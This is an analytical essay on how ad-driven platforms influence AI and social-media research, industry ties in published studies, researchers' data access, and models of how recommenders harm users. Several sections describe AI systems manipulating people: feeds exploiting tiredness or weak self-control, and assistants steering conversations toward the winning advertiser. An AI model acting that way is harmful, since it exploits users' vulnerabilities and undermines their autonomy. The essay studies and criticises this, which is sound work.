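Birhane and colleagues studied what the field values as well as who pays for it. They took 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading long-running machine learning conferences, half from 2008–2009 and half from 2018–2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the authors presented as a strength.

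Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of papers. Generalisation (working on new data) appeared in 89%, building on past work in 88%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, the value that manipulation threatens most directly. Only 15% connected the project to a societal need, and 98% did not mention possible harm. Between the two periods, the proportion of papers with company ties nearly doubled, to 79%, and the proportion with ties to the biggest technology companies more than tripled, to 66%.

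These findings don't establish that companies led researchers to care about performance and ignore people. Researchers writing about faster training have no particular reason to discuss autonomy, whoever funds them, and academics wanted accurate and efficient methods long before Facebook existed. If company money were the cause, the papers from 2018–2019 should show these values more strongly than those from 2008–2009. Birhane and colleagues leave comparisons between years to later work, but they have published all their annotations, so anyone could check. With about 50 papers in each period, only a large difference would be clear.

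The claim that the leading values in AI research favour the already powerful is more persuasive in one respect. If researchers admire large gains on large datasets, people with large datasets will receive most of the admiration, even if the researchers chose their values freely.

An earlier and much larger count is more favourable to company research. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) inspected almost 11,000 papers from three leading conferences over five years and found that industry papers did not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact. Ahmed and colleagues, however, cite research which found that private-sector AI researchers specialise in data-intensive methods, which displaces work on ethics, society and health. Both findings could be right, since a paper can mention social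 impact without being about it. Neither shows whether companies study the effects of their own products, which is the question that matters most for users.

### From computer vision to surveillance

Research in computer vision, the analysis of images and video by machine, is easier to trace to its uses because patents cite the papers they draw on. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They classed a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of indicator words. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

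Of the 1990s papers cited in patents, 50% were cited in at least one surveillance patent, and the share rose to 79% for papers from the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents grew more than fivefold, while the number cited only in other patents stayed roughly the same. The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. In the published version, 90% of these papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia (2025). The data was usually about bodies and faces.

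This measure defines surveillance broadly. It can include a car that brakes for pedestrians, because the car has to detect human bodies, and patent lawyers tend to list as many uses as they can. A patent also doesn't show that anyone built the product. The rise over time is harder to dismiss, because lawyers presumably listed as many uses as they could in the 1990s too.

Even so, this is weak evidence that advertising directs research. Computer vision began partly as a military technology for identifying targets, decades before anyone sold ads on a social network. According to ScienceBlog's *Computer Vision Research Fuels Mass Surveillance Machine*, Microsoft ranks first among the institutions behind the papers used in surveillance patents, followed by Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the University of Illinois. Microsoft earns most of its money from sources other than advertising. Kalluri and colleagues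 stress that surveillance research is normal across the field and not the work of a few companies. Police forces, armies and shops also want to identify people on camera, so platforms are one customer among several for research on watching people. They are by far the main customer for research on what people will click.

### Will companies trade in intentions?

Some critics expect platforms to move from selling people's attention to selling their intentions. *Beware the Intention Economy*, by the Cambridge researchers Chaudhary and Penn, made this argument in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 30 December 2024. In the attention economy, a platform sells access to people while they are looking at a screen. An assistant in the intention economy would work out what someone is likely to want, and companies would bid for the chance to supply it, perhaps before the person has decided.

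The argument has three steps. First, people tell chatbots things they would never reveal through clicks, and how they say them reveals more. Second, language models can turn these conversations into forecasts of what a person will do. Third, the assistant's owner can use those forecasts in an auction and steer the conversation towards the winning bidder. The University of Cambridge gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's complaint about overwork and offers to book the film ticket they had discussed. Tech Monitor describes another scenario, in which companies bid in real time to influence a user's intention to book a restaurant, flight or hotel.

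At the time, the Cambridge researchers called all this an "aspiration" of the industry. The early signs they cited included a 2023 request from OpenAI for data expressing human intention, a Meta dataset for recognising the intent behind images, and App Intents, an Apple tool that helps the phone predict what its owner will do next. Some of this evidence is weak. Programmers have long used "intent" for what a user wants a computer to do, such as set an alarm, and predicting which app someone wants doesn't involve selling their desires. The phrase "data that expresses human intention" could describe most of what people write.

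Two years later, much of the forecast has come true. ChatGPT now shows ads chosen by a system that infers from the conversation what a user wants, and OpenAI has tested sponsored agents. Meta's personal agent, Muse, is now in use, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that it could become highly profitable within a few years (Eastmoney, 2026). That month, DIGITIMES reported that Meta was promoting a shared standard for AI shopping agents.

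The most alarming possibility, a market in desires that people haven't formed yet, has not been shown to exist. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, advertisers can bid on a user's intention but can't change it through the assistant's advice. This is similar to a search engine selling ads beside a search for "hotels in Lisbon", where the user has also stated an intention. Selling forecasts of behaviour isn't new either, since Facebook has offered to find customers who were about to leave a brand.

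OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small compared with Meta's. At the end of August, OpenAI's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, while Meta's earned more than $60 billion in a single quarter. Chaudhary and Penn were right about the direction of the business and saw it sooner than many people. Whether assistants will shape users' intentions as well as detect them depends on choices that companies have only begun to make. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that technical limits wouldn't prevent this.

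### Does the money decide the topics?

Platforms direct the work of their own employees. The disputed claim is that their business model has shaped AI research as a whole, including research by people who have never worked for a platform. Chollet made a version of this claim in his 2018 thread about Facebook.

Research funding and research topics can be correlated without one causing the other. A platform that wants better language models will give grants to people who already work on language models. Funding and work on the topic would then rise together, even if every researcher would have done the same work without the grant. A third factor may also drive both. When neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images, companies and universities both moved towards them because they worked better. Hagendorff and Meding found that industry publishes on fashionable topics about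 two years before academia does. This could mean that industry leads academia, but it could equally mean that people with more computers discover first what works.

The history of the methods also partly contradicts the thesis that the platforms' business model directs AI research. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and Ahmed and colleagues use it as an example of basic research that was commercially useful almost at once. Ad revenue helped to pay for it, but the result was a general method, and Zhai and colleagues built their recommender years later by borrowing from language models. The same spending has given biologists, translators and doctors better tools, a real benefit of the business model that its critics tend to leave out.

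Ads are no longer the only large source of money. OpenAI mostly developed its models without advertising, selling subscriptions and business access, and Microsoft sells software and computing. Gerut cites an estimate that spending on technology infrastructure will reach $790 billion in 2026. Meta is expected to account for about $140 billion, less than a fifth of the total. A company that sells coding assistance to other companies wants a model that writes correct code, and it gains nothing from keeping programmers in the chat longer. But Alphabet and Meta still depend heavily on ads, and ChatGPT's move into advertising shows that a company can start with subscriptions and later add the incentive to keep users in the chat longer.

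A weaker version of the thesis holds up fairly well against these objections. Platforms can influence what academics study, without instructing them, by controlling which projects are easy to do. They release models and software that make some projects easy, but keep the behavioural data that others require. An outside researcher can quickly improve a ranking method using free code and a rented computer, but needs a platform's help to find out how that method affects people over several years. As a result, the field knows more about how to predict users' behaviour than about how prediction affects them, and this would be true even if no company had ever tried to discourage any research.

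If Chollet is right that general optimisation methods can be used against users, it hardly matters to those users whether ad money inspired the methods, but it matters a good deal for policy. If platforms direct research through grants, universities could refuse the money or disclose it. If platforms direct research through their control of data, refusing grants would change very little, and giving researchers access to the data would be more useful.

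### Evidence that could settle it

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. The comparison needs a second group, because topics change for everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that the proportion of their papers about predicting users changed like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who joined a platform | 10% | 30% |
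| Similar researchers who stayed at universities | 10% | 18% |

The first group rose by 20 percentage points and the second by 8, so at most 12 points would be due to the new job. Even those might have another cause, since people often change jobs because their interests have already changed.

Grants would allow a cleaner test. If a company funds the best 50 of 400 proposals, the applicants who narrowly succeeded should be much like those who narrowly failed. If only the successful applicants' research later shifted towards the company's interests, the money would be the likely reason. Only the companies know who was turned down, so they would have to release the lists.

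Changes in a platform's goals would also be useful evidence. In 2012 YouTube started to rank videos by watch time as well as clicks. If researchers funded by YouTube turned to predicting watch time soon afterwards, and similar researchers without that funding took much longer, the shift would be hard to explain as a general research trend. Internal records of which projects a company stopped, and why, would be better evidence, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit.

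Gnewuch and Ruas have made their data public, including the names of the funders, so anyone could compare papers funded by Google and Meta, which depend on ads, with papers funded by Nvidia and Microsoft, which mostly don't. If the business model directs research, the first group should focus more on predicting and influencing people, even after allowing for differences in computing power. If the two groups look the same, the cause is more likely to be the companies' size than the way they make money.

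## How independent is the research on these systems' effects?

A study showing that feeds harm people could lead to new regulation or drive users away, so platforms have more reason to influence this research than work on translation or faster chips. They are also well placed to do so because they hold most of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) measures how many researchers in this field have worked with the platforms or received funding from them.

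### Counting the ties

The study covers 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers looked for authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) in a public database of scientific papers and in companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They counted funding, employment, and joint work with a company's employees as links. A paper had a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

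| What the paper had | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An author working at a company | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A sign of a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, according to public records | 49% |

Even among the 227 papers whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The authors weren't necessarily lying. Joint work was the most common kind of tie, and many scientists wouldn't think of a former co-author as a competing interest. Someone who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher two years ago and now studies Twitter would count as having a tie. The same four researchers had already argued for stricter disclosure in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which describes papers that named a company as a funder and still declared no competing interests.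 That looks more like confusion about the rules than concealment.

Only 21% of authors had ties, compared with 49% of papers, because a paper counts if even one of its authors has a tie. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have about a 51% chance of including someone with a tie.

A small group of scientists had most of the ties to companies. The researchers counted each author's "company-years", the years in which the author received funding from a company or worked with its employees, with each company counted separately. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total, and one author had 33 company-years. Authors with at least three papers in the collection were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. It isn't clear whether the ties or the success came first, because a platform's data can help a scientist publish in *Science*,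 but platforms may also seek out scientists who are already successful.

Papers with company ties received roughly twice as much attention as the others, including more citations, news coverage and references in policy documents. Better data and company publicity may both contribute to this, as they may for companies' AI papers.

Other researchers can't easily check these figures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues have not released their data or code, because doing so would identify individual scientists. They also declare that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences two of them attended, and that Microsoft has given money and computing credits to a research centre that the same two are affiliated with.

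### Editors, reviewers and the 80% estimate

The researchers also identified 80 academics who had acted as editors for 167 of the papers. Editors with a recent tie handled 35% of these papers, and no published paper mentioned the editor's tie. Of the papers that editors with ties handled, 11% were by the editor's current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

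Editors were more likely to have a tie than authors (34% against 21%), but the researchers also searched editors' CVs, which list funding that public records often miss. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference, and the gaps in public records suggest that the figures for authors are too low.

The researchers estimated that about 80% of the papers had some connection to industry. They first counted 194 of the 295 papers (66%) with a known tie through an author or an editor. For the rest, they considered the peer reviewers, whose names journals usually keep secret. They could identify 82 reviewers, who had agreed to be named on 49 papers, and found that 29.9% of them had a recent tie. They then assumed that every remaining paper had two anonymous reviewers, who were as likely to have ties as the named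 ones. Adding the papers where at least one reviewer probably had a tie brought the total to 79.9%.

The assumption about anonymous reviewers could be wrong in either direction. Reviewers who agree to be named may be more senior, and senior scientists in this field tend to have more ties. But a reviewer with an awkward connection may prefer to stay anonymous. If no anonymous reviewer had a tie, the figure would stay at 66%.

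A bigger problem is that the 80% counts a paper by Meta's own staff the same as a paper with one reviewer who once wrote an article with someone at Google, even though that reviewer may have been the paper's harshest critic. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guess at how many papers had a connection to industry, but weak evidence of how many would have been different without one.

### Users or platforms?

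Bak-Coleman and colleagues also sorted the papers into five topics by the earlier work they cited. Roughly half of the papers on each of mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks had ties, as would be expected if ties were unrelated to topic. But ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on "platform dynamics", which dealt more with how networks are structured and change.

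Research on users tends to suggest different remedies from research on platforms. An experiment on why people share false headlines may lead to a reminder to check before sharing. Research on how a platform spreads those headlines may lead to a change in the product, which could cost the company more. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the focus on users to Coca-Cola's funding of research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Such research can be sound and even important, but it draws attention away from the drink's effects.

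A company can change a field's research without changing any scientist's mind, by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 50 researchers use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and another 50 use a method that finds it in 20%. If each publishes one paper, 40% of the papers report harm. If a company then funds only the second group, and the funding lets them publish twice as many papers, the share falls to 33%.

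However, the researchers say they can't show that company money redirected anyone's research. Companies may have supported people who were already studying misinformation, perhaps because the public was demanding action. Researchers who study networks may not have needed a company partner because they could use public data. If companies were trying to steer scientists away from damaging subjects, there might also have been an unusual pattern in mental health research, since some of the worst accusations against platforms concern mental health, but there was none.

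The study compares topics, not conclusions, so it doesn't show that papers with ties are more favourable to platforms. In medicine, researchers have compared conclusions, and company-funded trials routinely report better results for drugs and devices than other trials do. Researchers could do the same for social media by checking whether, among papers on a single question, those with ties find less harm. The study's results may also not apply to less prestigious journals, which it didn't cover.

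### How design can favour a platform

Researchers can report their results honestly and still make a product look more effective than it is, depending on what they measure. The 2025 paper gives the example of Twitter's research on notes that users write to correct misleading posts. Twitter measured how much engagement fell after a note appeared, but most sharing happens early. Suppose a post would get 1,000 shares, 800 of them before the note appears, and the note then halves the remaining 200. A study that starts counting when the note appears would report a 50% reduction, although the note prevented only 10% of the total.

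The standard of proof can also vary between studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a Meta study of benefits to well-being accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance, while the company's joint research with academics on possible harms to the 2020 election used much stricter tests. Strict tests are good practice when a study measures many outcomes, so the well-being study deserves the criticism.

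Working with academics does not necessarily make a company's research independent. Meta had to approve the designs of the 2020 election experiments, and the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, which criticises such projects, adds that academics often rely on a platform's own methods of classifying content, which makes the findings hard for others to reproduce.

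But some questions can't be answered without a platform's data, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. It recommends that journals enforce their disclosure rules and that companies' experiments on people require ethics board approval, as universities' experiments do. It doesn't call for academics to stop working with companies. Bak-Coleman has also urged journals to audit the social media papers they have published and correct them where necessary, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry*.

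### Losing access to the data

In the mid-2010s, researchers could get a lot of data from platforms through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Platforms began to restrict this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

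Even researchers with good access had incomplete data. APIs mostly showed what people posted and shared, and much less of what they saw. Researchers also had to delete any post that the platform later removed, so their collections tended to lose the worst content and make a platform look cleaner than it had been.

Researchers waited almost two years for data from Facebook's data-sharing programme, Social Science One. After several papers had appeared, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate. But outsiders had nothing to check the data against, so an error could go unnoticed for just as long whether or not it was deliberate.

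Researchers can also collect data without a platform's permission, either by copying public pages automatically (scraping) or by asking users for it, but this carries legal risks. Facebook threatened New York University's Ad Observatory for collecting data without authorisation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk responded with a lawsuit. Because of such cases, university lawyers may well advise young researchers to study something else.

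### Research that stays inside the company

Platforms do their own research on harm, but their scientists usually have to sign confidentiality agreements. Meta has published findings that Facebook helps people through grief, improves well-being and encourages voting. These findings may all be true, but outsiders can't tell how many unfavourable results the company left unpublished.

Most of what the public knows about such results comes from leaks. Documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, described internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. More recently, four Meta staff members gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive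 data, such as data about children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Privacy can justify deleting a child's details, but it doesn't require a company to suppress a general finding that contains no personal information. Meta and the staff disagree about whether the company suppressed such findings. Leaks are also a selective source, because leakers choose the most damaging documents.

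Meta has data on what teenagers see that outside researchers lack. Its internal research found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The feed may have caused the problems, or it may have been responding to what these teenagers already looked at. To find out, a researcher would need to know what each teenager saw and how they felt before and afterwards. Meta is now sharing data on teenagers with four outside research groups, through a project with the non-profit Center for Open Science, but the groups may not request the specific content that the teenagers saw.

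### Europe's attempt to open the data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. It covers services with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Companies that break the rules risk a fine of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026, the EU added ChatGPT to the services covered, as a search engine, which extended the duty to share data to a chatbot.

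Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). The procedures for requesting data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

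The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to comply. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, handle their applications faster, and drop contract terms that forbid them to scrape public data. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for an audit. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, so researchers can't yet judge the results.

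Meta settled part of its case with the European Commission on 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes binding commitments on how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, but none on data for researchers. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta offers outsiders an adequate tool for monitoring elections and public debate in real time. In December, Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet received firm enough commitments on this.

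The law is also unclear about what platforms have to hand over. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data", and that platforms prefer to take the word to mean anonymous, aggregated datasets they have prepared in advance. Such datasets might show that a million people watched a video, but not what the feed had shown each of them over the previous year.

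## In what sense are users' choices less their own?

We could know everything a feed showed someone and still not know whether it had wronged them. Suppose a woman opens a video app to watch for twenty minutes and stops two hours later than she intended. Nobody lied to her, and she could have closed the app at any moment, so it isn't obvious what went wrong, if anything did. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have given different answers, and each answer fits some variations of this case better than others.

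### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion gives people reasons and coercion takes away their other options, but both are done openly. Lying is one kind of manipulation, and playing on someone's mood without their noticing is another.

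On this view, manipulation damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions. Autonomy requires being able to think through one's options and act on the result, and having goals that one would accept as one's own on reflection. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people even when it leaves them better off, because it damages the process by which they decide. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. The harm can still be worth it, for example if manipulation is the only way to save a life.

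Whether the app manipulated the viewer that evening depends on details she can't see. If it only played the next video automatically, that wasn't manipulation, because she knew about it and the definition excludes open temptation. But if the system had learned from her records that she rarely stops after ten o'clock, and kept its most gripping videos until then, she couldn't easily find that out, even though she saw every video. Knowing in general that the app is designed to keep people watching wouldn't help her much. Susser and colleagues argue that people can neutralise an influence only if they understand who is behind it, how it works and why.

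The requirement of intention is harder to apply. A network trained on watch time may have learned to exploit tired people without anyone at the company deciding that it should. One could answer that the company intended to raise watch time by whatever means worked, and that this is intention enough. Some philosophers instead drop the requirement of secrecy. They call influence manipulative when whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it gives the person a good reason to act. That definition would cover ordinary autoplay, but probably also much ordinary advertising.

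### Nudges that adapt

A nudge changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. A cafeteria that puts the salad in front of the lasagne is nudging its customers. Yeung (2016) argues in *‘Hypernudge’* that software has made nudges much more powerful because it can adapt them to each person.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, suggests another based on the car's new position and current traffic. A "hypernudge" responds in this way to what the person has just done and to trends across all users, and it also collects data the company can use for other purposes. It can also affect far more people at once than the car or two affected by a speed hump, since one change by Facebook can affect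 millions.

This helps to explain why the viewer found it so hard to stop. She might have got used to a fixed temptation, but the feed keeps adapting to her as she resists. If she skips two cooking videos, it switches to football, and if she skips that too, it shows her a comedian.

Adaptation can't be the whole problem, though, since most drivers are happy with Google Maps, which adapts the route to a destination they entered. On a video app, the company has already chosen the goal, such as more watch time. If the viewer could set the goal herself, such as getting to bed by ten, the same methods would work in her favour. Yeung objects partly to this imbalance of power and doubts that asking individuals for consent can correct it.

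### Systems that gain from what users do

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, start from the conflicting interests of agents and users rather than from secrecy. A software agent whose reward depends on what users do can mildly coerce them with an advertisement they can't skip, deceive them with clickbait, trade with them by offering something useful in return for a click, or nudge them by exploiting their biases.

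For the first twenty minutes, the viewer seems to get fair entertainment in return for her attention. After that she would have been better off going to bed, but each further video still raised the system's reward. Burr and colleagues contrast this with a search engine, where a correct answer satisfies the user and ends the visit. Watching one video may make people want to watch another, so they can end up watching more than they intended.

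This account is probably the easiest of these to apply to a real feed, because an auditor could look up the reward without first deciding what users might have noticed. But a conflict of interest isn't wrong in itself. A baker also gains when a customer on a diet buys a second cake. Burr and colleagues deliberately avoid committing to an ethical theory, so judging the evening requires something more, such as evidence that the viewer wanted to stop.

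### Can later approval settle it?

One could ask a user whether she regrets an evening spent watching the feed. If she does, that is fairly good evidence against the feed. Her answer is harder to interpret if she has watched for two hours every night for a year and says she is happy with it, because her tastes may have changed in that time and she is judging by her current ones.

Suppose she rated two ways of spending an evening before she started using the app and again a year later:

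| | Reading | Watching videos |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings before | 8 | 5 |
| Her ratings a year later | 4 | 7 |

A user who used to read in the evenings now watches videos. The change makes each evening three points worse by her old ratings and three points better by her new ones. With either set of tastes, she prefers the evenings those tastes lead her to choose, and she would give the same ratings whether she had discovered a new pleasure or lost the patience for books.

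Asking the viewer in advance whether she would like her tastes to change, as Ashton and Franklin suggest, avoids some of this problem. But people are poor judges of pleasures they have never had, so they sometimes need persuading to try them. Another option is to ask her afterwards, once she has learned how the change came about. Salvi and colleagues did this on a small scale when they told e-book readers about the sponsorship, and most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. But a single sales pitch is easier to explain than a year of recommendations. Nobody could yet tell her how those recommendations had changed her, and they may also have influenced the standards by which she would judge the explanation.

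### More viewing, less benefit

Economists have tried to describe the harm more precisely by modelling it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that only wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. The platform is like a host who refills an empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guests loved them or were hoping someone would take them away.

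The model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
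- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The averages are then:

items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those that came after they had had enough. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected benefit is positive. With *W* set at 1 and *v* at 1.5, four feeds would give these results, rounded to whole numbers:

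| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds increase viewing by the same amount, but one makes the user happier and the other removes nearly all the benefit. A platform that measures only viewing can't tell them apart. With the last feed, a visit would average 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the user stops opening the app. The platform would see what looked like a devoted customer suddenly quitting.

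If the more gripping videos are also better, benefit can rise with viewing at first and fall only later, so the best feed may be somewhat moreish.

If each video lasts two minutes, the viewer who lost two hours wanted about 10 videos and watched another 60. Under the model, if that were her average evening, the videos she wanted would have to be worth at least seven times the alternative to justify opening the app. That seems unlikely, so either this was an unusually bad evening or she doesn't foresee how long she will stay. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users do foresee it, on average.

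In this model, the flaw comes from learning only from what people watched, so advertising is not solely to blame. A charity's feed or a well-meant browser extension trained the same way would have the same flaw. Advertising adds a reason not to correct it.

### Products that look better than they are

A platform can also harm users by knowing something they don't. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers products of uncertain quality. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. One of the paper's examples is mobile games that give new players easy wins and later sell them extras.

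The platform uses data on similar customers to learn which products are glossy. Customers know that glossy products exist but not that the platform can recognise them, so they infer nothing about a product from the platform's choice to offer it. They otherwise update their beliefs sensibly. The platform charges the most they will pay, which equals their estimate of the chance that the product is good.

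In a simplified, invented version, a platform has two products and sells a customer ten uses in all. Each use of a good product is worth $1 to the customer, and each use of a bad one is worth nothing. The customer thinks each product has a 50% chance of being good and knows that half of all bad products are glossy. The platform knows that one of its products is glossy, and therefore bad, and that the other is not glossy. If a product is bad but not glossy, it disappoints after one use, and the platform switches to the other product. The customer pays 50 cents for the first use of a product and more once it has worked without a fault.

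| Gloss lasts | Offered first | Platform earns | Value to customer | Customer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten uses | Glossy product | $6.50 | $0.00 | −$6.50 |
| All ten uses | Other product | $6.44 | $6.67 | +$0.22 |
| One use | Glossy product | $6.11 | $5.33 | −$0.78 |
| One use | Other product | $6.67 | $6.67 | $0.00 |

If the gloss lasts, the platform earns six cents more by starting with the glossy product, and the customer ends up $6.72 worse off. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more by starting with the other product, which also suits the customer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform's extra knowledge helps users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived.

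When gloss lasts, a larger catalogue can make things worse because the platform is more likely to find a glossy product in it. In the example, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the chance of at least one glossy product is 44% in a catalogue of two and 94% in a catalogue of ten.

The model is purely theoretical, and its result depends on customers being naive. If they understood what the platform knew, they could treat any offer other than their favourite as a warning, and the platform would gain nothing from its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people will learn this over time. The model fits the viewer's evening if the videos keep looking better than they turn out to be and she takes months to notice.

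An outsider would find it hard to tell when a system is offering a user only inferior, profitable options. Bruegel's *The dark side of artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that such a system responds to the user's behaviour, just as one that recommends what is best for the user does.

### Accurate predictions and bored users

In a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, described a harm that requires neither weak will nor hidden faults. Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that people need some exposure to a style of music before they enjoy it, but tire of it after too much.

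Suppose a listener's enjoyment over four sessions is 6, 5, 4 and 3 for a familiar genre, and 2, 4, 7 and 8 for a new one. The familiar genre has the higher total after two sessions, 11 to 6, but the new one is ahead after four, 21 to 18. A platform that tests both genres for only two sessions will drop the new one. Hip-hop might have failed such a test in 1978, since it took about two decades to become America's best-selling genre.

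The second problem in Knight's model is that a platform may treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality, when its own recommendations have helped make a style familiar or stale. Its forecasts can then become extremely accurate because they describe habits that the platform maintains. In the model, moderate error makes listeners better off because they hear tired favourites less often and unfamiliar music more often, but too much error makes them worse off.

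Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that Knight used no data on subscribers, and that a platform could add variety on purpose instead of relying on errors. Spotify has tried something like this. It tested a new podcast recommender on millions of users, and the largest gains were 14.3% in the discovery of new shows and 5.4% in listening outside people's habits. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show whether listeners were less bored.

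If Knight is right, the viewer loses something even on evenings when she stops on time. She chooses freely among the videos on offer, but their range is narrowing, and she doesn't miss the kinds of video she never learned to like.

### Would people rather use these services less?

The best evidence on self-control comes from *Digital Addiction*, an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut down for about three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, so some of it was evidently habit.

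Other participants could set daily time limits for themselves. They weren't paid to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Someone who always watched exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, which supports the suspicion that the viewer doesn't foresee her long evenings.

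The 31% is an average that depends on the model's assumptions, and people who volunteer for a study of screen time may be keener than most to cut down. Applied to the viewer's two hours and twenty minutes, it would account for about 43 minutes, far less than the two hours she regrets. People apparently do want the other 69% of their use.

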